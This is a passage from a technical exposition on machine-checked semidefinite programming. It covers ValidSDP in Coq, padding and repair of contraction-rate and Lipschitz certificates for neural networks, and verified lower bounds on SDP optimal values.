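A program inside Coq takes $\beta$ and $G$, computes $d$ and runs the shifted Cholesky factorisation. Coq also checks a proof that the inequality holds if the program returns "true". This proof uses a formal version of Rump's theorem, whose constant differs from the original only in negligible terms. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023) report that, in *ValidSDP*, six pages of paper proof for the Cholesky theorem became 5,100 lines of Coq. The Rocq package *coq-libvalidsdp* provides these rounding-error proofs separately.

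The data structures that make proofs easy are too slow to compute with. The developers therefore wrote each algorithm in a general form, proved it correct for those structures, and then proved that a version with efficient structures gives the same results.

The most useful part of *ValidSDP* for a recurrent certificate may be a smaller command, `posdef_check`, which, according to the documentation, proves that a given matrix is positive definite. Applying it to $-M$ would give a machine-checked proof of the matrix inequality. The proof that the inequality implies contraction would still be on paper unless someone formalised it too.

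### Running times

Roux compared ValidSDP with other tools on 42 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The problems came from global optimisation, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture and program invariants, three of which are known to be false. ValidSDP proved 27 inequalities. A tool by Monniaux and Corbineau, which rounds the solver's output to exact rational numbers, proved 20. NLCertify, which also uses exact arithmetic inside Coq, proved 14, though it applies only to inequalities on a box. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems. A dash means the tool found no proof in time or does not apply.

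| Problem | Variables | Degree | ValidSDP, 2017 | ValidSDP, 2023 | Monniaux and Corbineau | NLCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adaptativeLV | 4 | 4 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| heart | 8 | 4 | 38 | 17 | 269 | – |
| fs461 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 5.2 | 11 | 7.5 |
| fs260 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 6.0 | – | – |
| fs890 | 6 | 4 | – | – | 7.8 | – |
| ex5_d8 | 3 | 16 | 324 | 354 | – | – |
| ex6_d6 | 4 | 12 | 502 | – | – | – |
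| ex4_d8 | 2 | 24 | – | 83 | – | – |

On small problems, exact arithmetic is just as fast or faster. Its running time grows quickly with problem size, because the numerators and denominators get longer as the computation proceeds, while floating-point numbers have a fixed length. The comparison even favours Monniaux and Corbineau's tool, since its times do not include a check by a proof assistant. However, their tool proved fs890 in under eight seconds, and ValidSDP did not prove it in either year.

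In 2017, ValidSDP typically took ten to fifty times as long as OSDP, which performs the same check without a formal proof. Most of the extra time went into floating-point arithmetic, because Coq could not use the processor's floating-point unit and emulated each operation with integers, which was about a thousand times slower.

Coq has had direct access to the hardware's floating-point operations since version 8.11 (January 2020), through work described in *Primitive Floats in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2019). *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) reports that this made numerical proofs at least ten times faster. Total running time improved less, because the solver and other parts of the process take as long as before. In the 2023 timings, ValidSDP usually took about five times as long as OSDP, and it proved 29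 of the 42 inequalities. *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* (Roux, 2025) gives an example in which ValidSDP takes 0.46 seconds to prove that a polynomial with more than 80 lines of coefficients is non-negative.

The faster computation requires more trust. Coq cannot prove how a processor behaves, so the developers added axioms stating that each hardware operation matches a precise specification. A wrong axiom could in principle let someone prove a false statement. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq*, list two errors that the developers found and fixed in these specifications after 2019, one in a comparison and one in the classification of numbers by sign. A stability certificate is much less likely to be wrong because of such an error than because of a solver's residual, but the guarantee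 now depends on the axioms being true as well as on Coq's logic.

### Tight inequalities

These tests cannot prove an inequality that holds with equality somewhere, however careful the error analysis. Rump points out that deciding whether a singular matrix is positive semidefinite is an ill-posed problem. A method that allows for any error, however small, therefore cannot decide this case. Higher precision narrows the undecided band around zero but does not eliminate it.

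The limit matters little for a contraction rate, since claiming a slightly slower rate restores the margin. Such an adjustment does not help when the problem's structure makes the inequality tight, as with an integrator that the LMI does not allow feedback to stabilise, or a polynomial that must be zero at a known point. The proof then needs exact arithmetic unless the user can remove the degenerate direction beforehand.

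## Margins, padding and repair

When a solver minimises a contraction rate, it returns a certificate that either has no margin or violates the inequality by an amount within the solver's tolerance. Rump's test rejects both kinds. To get a certificate that passes, the user can give the solver a stronger inequality than the theorem requires, or keep the solver's matrices and claim a slightly weaker result. Either approach needs a sensible way to measure a margin.

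### Fixing the scale

The contraction inequality has no natural scale, because multiplying $P$ and $L$ by 1,000 multiplies $M$ and its margin by 1,000. Solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, so users often replace $M \prec 0$ with a condition such as $M \preceq -10^{-6}I$. This condition is no stronger than the original, because if some $P$ and $L$ give a margin of $10^{-9}$, then $1000P$ and $1000L$ give $10^{-6}$. The same argument applies to $M \preceq -I$.

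The condition $P \succeq I$, recommended earlier, rules out solutions so small that the solver's error exceeds them. Requiring $P \succeq 1000I$ adds no benefit, because the solvers' tolerances grow with the numbers.

The lower bound alone still lets the solver inflate the margin by scaling everything up. It is therefore better to require

$$I \preceq P \preceq \kappa I$$

for some chosen $\kappa$. The upper bound also limits how far two trajectories can separate before they converge. If the network contracts at rate $r$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_P$, then after $k$ steps the ordinary distance between two trajectories is at most $\sqrt\kappa\,r^k$ times the initial distance. With $\kappa = 10^8$, the guarantee permits a temporary growth by a factor of almost 10,000.

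A margin $m$ can also be expressed as a change in the rate. Lowering $r^2$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta P$ to the upper left block of $M$ and leaves the other blocks unchanged, so the inequality still holds if $\delta \le m/\lambda_{\max}(P)$. This ratio is more informative than $m$ because it stays the same when $P$ and $L$ are rescaled.

### Padding

For a sum of squares, the test in the previous section succeeds if the Gram matrix $G$ satisfies $G - sd\,I \succ 0$, where $s$ is the order of $G$ and $d$ is the largest error in a coefficient. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, propose a padding procedure for this purpose. Instead of $G \succeq 0$, the user asks the solver for

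$$G \succeq s\delta I,$$

where $\delta$ is a prediction of $d$.

An interior-point solver stops when its errors fall below a threshold that the user knows in advance. Roux (2025) explains in *Numerical Computations and Proofs* that this threshold gives an upper estimate of $d$ before the solver runs, so the prediction is possible even though $d$ depends on the solver's answer. Rump's constant is so much smaller than $s\delta$ that it needs no separate allowance. After the run, the user must still compute a rigorous bound on the actual $d$ and apply the test, because the solver may have stopped early or used a looser fallback tolerance.

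Padding would still be necessary if the solver used more accurate arithmetic. Roux points out that an interior-point method approaches the optimum without reaching it in finitely many steps, so even a version in exact rational arithmetic would return an approximation. Linear programming has the simplex method, which moves between corners of the feasible set and reaches an optimal one exactly, but semidefinite programming has no equivalent.

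The same idea works for the contraction LMI. The user asks for $-M \succeq \rho I$, and the solver returns $P$ and $L$ with

$$-M = \rho I + S + R,$$

where $S$ is the positive semidefinite slack and $R$ is the residual. The smallest eigenvalue of $-M$ is therefore at least $\rho - \|R\|$. For a network of 1,000 neurons, $M$ has 2,000 rows. If the constant terms have entries of at most 1, as with $P \succeq I$, MOSEK's default test bounds each entry of $R$ by $2\times10^{-8}$, so $\|R\|$ is at most $4\times10^{-5}$. Setting $\rho = 10^{-4}$ leaves ample room for Rump's constant. At MOSEK's fallback tolerance, the bound on $\|R\|$ rises to 0.04. A user who sees that the solver has stalled can measure the residual and solve again with a $\rho$ about twice as large.

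The test fails if the padding is too small, but too much padding can make a solvable problem infeasible. Twice the predicted residual is a reasonable starting value. If the solver reports infeasibility, the user can reduce the padding or weaken the claim.

### Experiments with padding

Roux and colleagues developed the procedure after finding that existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming often failed on their problems, and they describe their own experiments as preliminary but successful. The need is clear from an example in Roux's later account. A program starts with $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1.5^2$ and repeatedly replaces $x_1$ by $x_1x_2$ and then $x_2$ by the negative of the new $x_1$. The solver SDPT3 was asked for a polynomial that stays non-negative throughout, and it returned

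$$p = 1 + 2.46x_1^2 + 2.46x_2^2 - 5\times10^{-7}x_1^4 - 2.46x_1^2x_2^2 - 5\times10^{-7}x_2^4.$$

All the standard error measures were below $10^{-8}$, yet the program can leave the set where $p \ge 0$. Three steps from $x_1 = x_2 = \sqrt{1.125}$, on the edge of the initial disc, lead to about $(-1.60,\ 1.60)$, where $p \approx -2.6$.

Roux used the validation method to prove a degree-eight invariant for the program described earlier, whose proposed degree-six invariant was false. Roux and collaborators also built the method into Alt-Ergo, a theorem prover for program verification, which could then solve numerical problems that other provers of the time could not. They used twice the necessary padding in Alt-Ergo because solvers often return matrices slightly outside the cone. The extended prover verified control programs with up to a dozen variables, while its competitors could handle only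 two. It was not competitive with the best provers on general collections of polynomial problems, where the numerical check failed mostly because the feasible set had no interior.

The difference between the two groups of problems is encouraging for stability certificates, because engineers design controllers to tolerate small errors, so the properties to be proved usually hold with a margin.

### What a margin costs

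For the one-neuron network with $P = 1$, the cost of padding has an exact formula. The condition $-M \succeq \rho I$ reads

$$(r^2-\rho)(2L-1-\rho) \ge L^2w^2,$$

with both factors on the left non-negative. The choice $L = 1+\rho$ allows the smallest rate, which satisfies

$$r^2 = w^2 + \rho(1+w^2).$$

The table applies this to $w = 0.9$. Its last column gives the number of steps after which the certificate guarantees that a distance has halved.

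| Claimed rate | Largest possible margin | Steps to halve a distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 0.9001 | $9.9\times10^{-5}$ | 6.6 |
| 0.91 | 0.010 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.094 | 69.0 |

Claiming a rate of 0.95 instead of 0.9 gives a margin of about 0.05 but doubles the guaranteed halving time. A much smaller margin is enough here. Even if every entry of the residual were $10^{-4}$, the default tolerance of SCS, the eigenvalues would move by at most $2\times10^{-4}$, and a claimed rate of 0.9003 would allow for that change.

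### Solving twice

Another way to obtain a margin is to find the best rate, relax it slightly, and solve again with no objective. Mathematicians who compute upper bounds on the density of sphere packings do this because they also need exactly valid solutions. *Upper bounds for packings of spheres of several radii* (2012) relaxes the objective by $\eta = 10^{-5}$. The value of $\eta$ must be small enough not to weaken the bound much and large enough to leave a feasible set with a good interior.

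The second solve helps because, without an objective, most interior-point solvers move towards the analytic centre of the feasible set, the point where the determinant of the matrix in the LMI is largest. For $w = 0.9$, $r = 0.95$ and $P = 1$, the centre is at $L = r^2/w^2 \approx 1.11$. Its margin is 0.0495, close to the best possible 0.0511, even though the solve does not maximise the margin. The normalisation also matters here, because without an upper bound on $P$ the determinant grows without limit as $P$ and $L$ are scaled up, and there is no centre.

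*New upper bounds for the density of translative packings* (2015) warns that many interior-point solvers work with positive definite matrices throughout but round the final answer to the boundary of the cone. It also reports that double-precision solvers found no feasible solution to its packing problem, so a higher-precision solver was necessary.

### When padding cannot work

If the test succeeds, some positive definite matrix near $G$ reproduces the polynomial exactly, so the original problem has a strictly feasible solution. No amount of padding can therefore make the test succeed on a problem without a strictly feasible solution.

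For example, the Gram matrix of $(x^2-1)^2$ has order 3, so the test requires a padding of $3\delta$. The polynomial fails the test because the solver can achieve a padding of at most $\delta$, even if it may change every coefficient by $\delta$. Tightening the tolerance doesn't help, because it reduces both numbers in proportion.

Such problems are common in program verification. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) reports that adding a small perturbation to enforce strict inequalities did not work on its examples. Requiring $X - \varepsilon I \succeq 0$ may make all the computed eigenvalues of $X$ positive, but according to *Exact semidefinite programming bounds for packing problems* (2020), then rounding $X$ onto the exact equations is likely to turn some of them negative.

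### Repairing a contraction rate

Padding requires another run of the solver. Often the matrices from the first run are good enough, and only the claimed rate is too ambitious. For fixed $P$ and $L$ with $2L - P \succ 0$, one can eliminate the lower right block of $-M$. This operation, called taking the Schur complement, shows that $M \preceq 0$ holds exactly when

$$r^2P \succeq W^\top L(2L-P)^{-1}LW.$$

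The smallest rate that these matrices certify is therefore given by

$$r_{\min}^2 = \lambda_{\max}\big(P^{-1}W^\top L(2L-P)^{-1}LW\big).$$

The user can compute this eigenvalue in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without rigorous error bounds, then raise the result slightly and apply Rump's test to $-M$ at the new rate. If the test fails, the user raises the rate further and repeats the test. Each attempt takes one factorisation. The repaired certificate proves contraction as long as the final rate is below 1.

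Suppose a solver returns $L = 1.01$ and $r = 0.9$ for the neuron with $w = 0.9$ and $P = 1$. The smallest eigenvalue of $-M$ is about $-4.4\times10^{-5}$, so the certificate is invalid. The formula gives $r_{\min} \approx 0.900044$, and $r = 0.90005$ passes the test. The repair raises $r$ only slightly because an error of $\delta$ in $L$ multiplies $r_{\min}^2$ by only about $1+\delta^2$.

Repair can also succeed where padding fails. When $w = 1-10^{-9}$, the network contracts, but the best margin at any rate below 1 is less than $10^{-9}$, well below the usual solver tolerance. With $P = L = 1$ and $r = 1 - 5\times10^{-10}$, the smallest eigenvalue of $-M$ is about $5\times10^{-10}$. The proof succeeds because this is several hundred thousand times what Rump's test requires.

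### Repairing a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can amplify a change in its input. Engineers can use such a bound for a neural controller to prove that the controller and the machine it controls are stable together. LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) computes a bound by semidefinite programming. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) describes it as the least conservative bound available with a polynomial-time guarantee for activations with slopes between 0 and 1.

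Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_1\phi(W_0x+b_0)+b_1,$$

and let $T$ be a diagonal matrix of non-negative multipliers. After a change of variables, the LipSDP inequality is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma I & -W_0^\top T \\ -TW_0 & 2T-W_1^\top W_1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

If it holds, $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt\gamma$. The proof resembles the one for contraction. For two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, let $\Delta h$ be the difference between the hidden layer's outputs, and let $z$ stack $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. Then

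$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_1\Delta h\|^2 = z^\top Kz + 2\Delta h^\top T(W_0\Delta x-\Delta h),$$

and both terms on the right are non-negative. The scale of $T$ is fixed here, because the term $W_1^\top W_1$ does not change with the unknowns.

To repair a solver's answer, keep $T$ and discard $\gamma$. First verify with Rump's test that

$$D = 2T - W_1^\top W_1 \succ 0.$$

The entries of $W_1^\top W_1$ are sums of many products, so the allowance for assembly errors must grow with the number of outputs. Given $D \succ 0$, the smallest valid squared constant is

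$$\gamma_{\min} = \lambda_{\max}\big(W_0^\top TD^{-1}TW_0\big).$$

A rigorous upper bound on this eigenvalue completes the proof. As with the contraction rate, the easiest way to get one is to compute $\gamma_{\min}$ approximately, raise it a little and test whether the whole matrix $K$ is positive definite. This avoids inverting $D$ rigorously, and a successful test also proves $D \succ 0$, because $D$ is a diagonal block of $K$.

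Raising $\gamma$ does not help if $D$ has a negative eigenvalue. Let $v$ satisfy $v^\top Dv < 0$, and set $\Delta x = 0$ and $\Delta h = v$. Then $z^\top Kz = v^\top Dv$, which does not involve $\gamma$, so the inequality fails for every $\gamma$. For the same reason, raising $r$ cannot repair a contraction certificate in which $2L-P$ has a negative eigenvalue.

This can easily happen in a pruned network, where some hidden neurons no longer affect the output. Take

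$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second neuron has output weight zero, and its ideal multiplier is also zero. If a solver returns $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = -10^{-9}$, the last diagonal entry of $K$ is $-2\times10^{-9}$, and no $\gamma$ makes $K$ positive semidefinite. Changing $t_2$ to exactly zero makes the inequality true at $\gamma = 1$, but $K$ is then singular and fails Rump's test. With $t_2 = 10^{-6}$, $D$ is positive definite and

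$$\gamma_{\min} = \frac{t_1^2}{2t_1-1} + \frac{9t_2}{2} = 1.0000045.$$

The Lipschitz bound rises from 1 to about 1.0000023. Deleting the unused neuron would avoid even this small loss.

For larger networks, there is a systematic repair. Let $\sigma$ be an upper bound on the largest singular value of $W_1$, with $\sigma > 0$. The multipliers $T_0 = \sigma^2I$ make $D \succeq \sigma^2I$ and give a squared constant of at most $\sigma^2\|W_0\|^2$, so $K$ is positive definite for any larger $\gamma_0$. Now mix the two candidates:

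$$T' = (1-\theta)T+\theta T_0, \qquad \gamma' = (1-\theta)\gamma+\theta\gamma_0.$$

If the solver's $K$ has smallest eigenvalue $-v$ and the safe candidate's $K$ has margin $m_0$, a mixture with weight $\theta$ on the safe candidate is positive definite for every $\theta$ above $v/(v+m_0)$. For $v = 10^{-6}$ and $m_0 = 0.1$, a weight of about $10^{-5}$ is enough. The user can then keep $T'$ and lower $\gamma'$ to the value from the Schur complement. LipSDP always has a safe candidate, so its answers can always be repaired. For contraction, finding one may be as hard as solving the original problem.

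### Multipliers from explicit formulas

The matrix $T_0$ above came from a formula, without a solver. Several recent methods for deep networks develop this idea, because LipSDP becomes too slow for large ones. Syed and Hu start from a recursion that eliminates one layer at a time. For a network with $l$ hidden layers and weights $W_0,\dots,W_l$, let $N_1 = I$ and compute, for $k = 1,\dots,l$,

$$\Gamma_k = W_{k-1}N_k^{-1}W_{k-1}^\top, \qquad N_{k+1} = 2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_k\Gamma_k\Lambda_k,$$

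where $\Lambda_k$ is a positive diagonal matrix. The multipliers are valid if every $N_{k+1}$ is positive definite, which is equivalent to

$$\Lambda_k^{-1} \succ \tfrac12\Gamma_k.$$

The squared Lipschitz bound is then $\lambda_{\max}(W_lN_{l+1}^{-1}W_l^\top)$.

Any diagonal matrix larger than $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ will do for $\Lambda_k^{-1}$. ECLipsE-Fast, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, uses $\lambda_{\max}(\Gamma_k)I$. Syed and Hu propose four more general choices:

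- ECLipsE-SN divides that matrix by a constant $c$ between 0 and 2, so ECLipsE-Fast is the case $c = 1$.
- ECLipsE-GC replaces the eigenvalue by the sum of the absolute values in each row of $\Gamma_k$, again divided by $c$. Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by row sums, guarantees that this works.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns before taking the sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift splits off the diagonal part of $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ and bounds only the remainder by its largest singular value, multiplied by a constant $c > 1$.

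They compared the bounds on networks trained to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Smaller bounds are better.

| Method | 100 neurons per layer | 200 neurons | 300 neurons | 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 18.79 | 19.66 | 19.50 | 19.92 |
| ECLipsE-SN, $c=1.3$ | 17.40 | 19.29 | 18.75 | 19.04 |
| ECLipsE-GC, $c=1.99$ | 18.23 | 20.58 | 20.82 | 21.38 |
| ECLipsE-GCS, $c=1.99$ | 17.71 | 19.28 | 19.20 | 19.92 |
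| ECLipsE-Shift, $c=1.7$ | 17.32 | 19.04 | 18.44 | 18.92 |

ECLipsE-Shift gave the best bounds on all four networks, while ECLipsE-GC did worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three. But on random networks with up to 100 layers, ECLipsE-GC gave the best bounds, such as 67.64 compared with 74.57 for 100 layers of 100 neurons. Since each bound is valid, a user can compute them all and report the smallest.

These formulas avoid the solver's residual, but a computer still evaluates them with rounding and approximate eigenvalues. How much error the multipliers tolerate depends on $c$. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a largest eigenvalue, approaches it from below. The multipliers remain valid if the estimate is almost 50% too low with $c = 1$, up to 35% with $c = 1.3$, and only 0.5% with $c = 1.99$. Syed and Hu used 1.99 only for the two methods based on row sums, which a computer can evaluate to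 many digits.

The last step has no such slack. If power iteration underestimates $\lambda_{\max}(W_lN_{l+1}^{-1}W_l^\top)$, the reported Lipschitz bound is too small and may be false. The remedy is again to raise the bound slightly and test the full LipSDP matrix. Only neighbouring layers interact in this matrix, so a sparse factorisation takes little computation even for 100 layers. However, the multipliers may differ greatly in size between layers. With the simplest formula, which multiplies the layers' norms, they shrink by a factor of 4 per layer if each weight matrix has norm 2, or by a factor of about $10^{60}$ over 100 layers. The power-of-two scaling described with Rump's test removes this imbalance.

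If the largest singular value of a recurrent network's $W$ is below 1, the equally simple choice $P = L = I$ certifies contraction at any rate between that value and 1. Many contracting networks have a largest singular value of 1 or more and need a more complicated $P$.

### Badly scaled matrices

A useful $P$ can have eigenvalues of very different sizes. YALMIP's *Debugging numerical problems*, a guide for users of a MATLAB modelling toolbox, lists very large and very small numbers among the data that can cause solvers to fail. The linear system from the section on problems without a margin is an example:

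$$x^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}x, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10^8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Call the system matrix $A$. At the rate $r = 0.9001$, the certificate requires

$$r^2P - A^\top PA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.00018001 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 18000 \end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

This is true, with a smallest eigenvalue of about $1.35\times10^{-4}$. But for a $P$ of size $10^8$, Clarabel's default test permits a residual of about 1.

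Measuring the second coordinate in units 10,000 times smaller turns $P$ into the identity and the matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.8001\times10^{-4} & -0.9\times10^{-4} \\ -0.9\times10^{-4} & 1.8\times10^{-4} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is about $9\times10^{-5}$, slightly less than before, but the unknowns are now of order 1 and the permitted residual is around $10^{-8}$. The same claim, which had far too little margin in the old units, now has thousands of times the margin it needs.

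In a neural network, one can always rescale individual coordinates. If $\tilde x = Ex$ for a positive diagonal matrix $E$, the new weights are $EWE^{-1}$, and the rescaled activations still have slopes between 0 and 1. A change that mixes coordinates would destroy this structure, because $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. The user can instead leave the network unchanged, substitute $P = B^\top\tilde PB$, and search for $\tilde P$. A good choice for $B$ is the Cholesky factor of a rough $P$ from a first solve, since $\tilde P$ is then close to the identity.

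A change of coordinates can also help when testing a finished certificate. For any square matrix $C$, if $C^\top(-M)C$ is positive definite, so is $-M$. $C$ need not be an exact inverse, so the user can compute it in ordinary arithmetic. Only the product $C^\top(-M)C$ needs rigorous error bounds.

### Claims with nothing to concede

Rates and gains are easy to weaken because they can be increased gradually. The size of a region can also be adjusted gradually. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) encloses the possible states of a program in ellipsoids and enlarges them by a factor $1+\epsilon$ so that an interval version of Cholesky factorisation can confirm the inequalities. For a neural controller, the user can instead shrink the ellipsoid of initial states from which convergence is guaranteed. The activations then receive a smaller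 range of inputs, and tighter slope bounds may restore a margin in the LMI.

Many applications limit how far a claim can be weakened. A contraction rate must stay below 1. If the stability of a controlled machine depends on the controller's Lipschitz constant being below 20, a bound of 19.92 can be raised by only 0.4%.

A system that is stable but not contracting may have no certificate with a positive margin. For example, a rotation of the plane, $x^+ = Ax$ with $A^\top A = I$, keeps all distances constant. The certificate $P = I$, $r = 1$ is valid, but the matrix $r^2P - A^\top PA$ is zero, and no other $P$ gives a positive margin at $r = 1$. Raising $r$ to $1+10^{-9}$ creates a margin, but the certificate then allows distances to grow without limit, so it no longer proves stability. It still guarantees that no distance grows by more than about 0.1% over a million steps.

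## Verified bounds on the optimal value

Some claims rest on the optimal value of an SDP, such as claims about the worst-case gain of a control loop, the size of a reachable set or the smallest safety margin over all possible states. For these, the user needs a proved bound on that value.

Take a safety margin that is a quadratic function of the state $x$, where the possible states satisfy some known quadratic equations. Let $z$ be the vector $(1, x)$ and let $X = zz^\top$. Both the margin and the equations are linear in $X$. Dropping the requirement that $X$ has rank one gives an SDP in equality form:

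$$p^* = \min\ \mathrm{tr}(CX) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}(A_iX) = b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m, \qquad X \succeq 0.$$

Every possible state corresponds to a feasible $X$, so the true margin is never below $p^*$. But if a solver returns 0.01 when $p^*$ is −0.01, the user may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

### A lower bound from any approximate answer

The dual problem maximises $b^\top y$ subject to the LMI $C - \sum_i y_iA_i \succeq 0$. Jansson and colleagues prove a lower bound on $p^*$ that works for any vector $y$, even one that violates the LMI. Let

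$$D = C - \sum_i y_iA_i.$$

For every feasible $X$, the equations $\mathrm{tr}(A_iX) = b_i$ give

$$\mathrm{tr}(CX) = b^\top y + \mathrm{tr}(DX).$$

If $D \succeq 0$, the last term is non-negative and $b^\top y$ is a lower bound. This is ordinary weak duality. If $D$ has a negative eigenvalue, let $d < 0$ be a proved lower bound on its eigenvalues, let $s$ be its order, and suppose that no eigenvalue of $X$ exceeds a known number $\bar x$. With the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $q_k$ of $D$,

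$$\mathrm{tr}(DX) = \sum_{k=1}^s \lambda_k\, q_k^\top Xq_k.$$

Each factor $q_k^\top Xq_k$ lies between 0 and $\bar x$, and each $\lambda_k$ is at least $d$, so the sum is at least $s\,d\,\bar x$. Therefore

$$p^* \ge b^\top y + s\,d\,\bar x.$$

For a matrix of order 100 with $\bar x = 1$ and $d = -10^{-8}$, the correction lowers the bound by only $10^{-6}$. If the user knows an upper bound $\tau$ on the trace of $X$, the correction $d\,\tau$ is enough, because $D - dI \succeq 0$ implies $\mathrm{tr}(DX) \ge d\,\mathrm{tr}(X)$.

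With a finite $\bar x$, a poor $y$ gives a weak bound but never a false one, regardless of why the solver stopped or how large its residuals were. The user has to evaluate $b^\top y$ and $D$ in interval arithmetic and prove the eigenvalue bound $d$, for instance with Rump's Cholesky test. The user also has to prove that $\bar x$ holds for at least one optimal $X$.

The same reasoning helps with sums of squares on a bounded domain. The polynomial $p(x) = x^4 - (2+10^{-8})x^2 + 1$ takes negative values, so no repair can turn the Gram matrix of $(x^2-1)^2$ into a proof that $p \ge 0$. But for $|x| \le 1$,

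$$p(x) = (x^2-1)^2 - 10^{-8}x^2 \ge -10^{-8},$$

and this bound is exact, since $p(1) = -10^{-8}$.

### When no bound on the solution is known

If $\bar x$ is infinite, the formula gives a finite bound only when $D \succeq 0$. If this test fails, the algorithm of Jansson and colleagues replaces $C$ by $C - \varepsilon I$ and solves again. This is the padding method from the previous section, with the padding adjusted after each failure. The first $\varepsilon$ is twice the measured violation; if the test fails again, the algorithm adds four times the new violation, and so on. It stops when the solver reports that the perturbed LMI is infeasible, or after a set number of attempts. A successful run also proves that $y$ satisfies the LMI exactly.

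Solving again takes longer but can give a much tighter result than a loose a priori bound. *VSDP 2020 manual* (Jansson, 2022) compares the two on a version of the three-by-three problem that SDPT3 had trouble with. The optimal value is −0.5, and the approximate values come from the solver SeDuMi. With an a priori bound of $10^5$ on the eigenvalues of $X$ and the entries of $y$, the verified lower and upper bounds differed by $3.4\times10^{-4}$. Solving again reduced the difference to $8.2\times10^{-6}$. The largest eigenvalue of the optimal $X$ is only about 5,000, so the a priori bound was about 20 times too large. Jansson and colleagues recommend an infinite bound over an unreasonably large one.

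### Shifting the dual variables

The trace of $X$ is sometimes fixed by the problem, and then the correction is especially simple. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, study computers that repeatedly average their states with their neighbours' and add random noise to protect their data. The noise they need depends on a squared sensitivity,

$$\max_{c \in \{-1,1\}^T} c^\top Mc,$$

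where $T$ is the number of rounds and $M$ is a known matrix. If the computed value is too small, the computers add too little noise and the privacy guarantee is false.

Finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard for general $M$, so Koskela and Kulkarni replace $cc^\top$ by any $X \succeq 0$ with ones on its diagonal. Every $y$ with $\mathrm{Diag}(y) - M \succeq 0$ then gives the upper bound $\sum_i y_i$. Their solver, Clarabel, may return a $y$ that slightly violates this condition. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{Diag}(y) - M$ is $-t$, they add $t$ to every $y_i$, which makes the matrix positive semidefinite and raises the bound by $Tt$. This is the trace correction from above, because the trace of $X$ is always $T$.

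For a two-by-two example, let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared sensitivity is 1.6, attained at $c = (1, 1)$. Suppose a solver returns $y = (0.8,\ 0.7998)$. The sum, 1.5998, is too small to be a valid upper bound, and the matrix

$$\mathrm{Diag}(y) - M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.2998 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a smallest eigenvalue of about $-0.00010002$. Adding $0.00010002$ to both entries of $y$ gives a bound of about 1.60000004.

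Koskela and Kulkarni do not bound the rounding error in the computed eigenvalue, which leaves a tiny gap in the proof. A slightly larger shift closes this gap. With $t = 0.000101$, the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted matrix is about $10^{-6}$, so the matrix easily passes Rump's test, and the proved bound is 1.600002.

### Robustness bounds for neural networks

Researchers used the same idea earlier to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a network's classification. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, look for an upper bound on a quantity that is positive only if some permitted change causes a misclassification. They describe each ReLU by quadratic constraints and attach non-negative multipliers $\lambda$ to these. Any choice of multipliers gives an upper bound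 of the form

$$c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 \max_z\, z^\top M(\lambda)z,$$

where $z$ contains the number 1 and the $N$ activations, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The maximum is hard to compute but easy to bound. If $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\lambda) \succeq 0$ for some non-negative vector $\kappa$, then

$$z^\top M(\lambda)z \le \sum_i \kappa_iz_i^2 \le \sum_i \kappa_i.$$

If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue $-\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every $\kappa_i$ restores the condition and raises the final bound by at most $(N+1)\delta/2$. The a priori bound comes from the limits on the activations, which can be computed by propagating intervals through the network layer by layer.

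The optimiser can therefore stop at any iteration and still have a valid bound, so a simple first-order method is accurate enough. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations, compared with the fourth power for a standard interior-point method. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the share of test images proved robust rose from 1% with linear programming to 88%. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 6% to 40%.

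The bound still requires a proved value for $\delta$. As with the Lipschitz formulas, stopping an iterative eigenvalue method early can make the bound false, here because the shift is too small.

### The upper bound

An upper bound on $p^*$ needs a matrix $X$ that satisfies the equations exactly and is positive semidefinite. The solver's $X$ satisfies the equations only approximately, and near the optimum it is almost singular. Jansson and colleagues proceed as follows:

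1. Solve the problem with the stronger condition $X \succeq \varepsilon I$, to leave some room for corrections.
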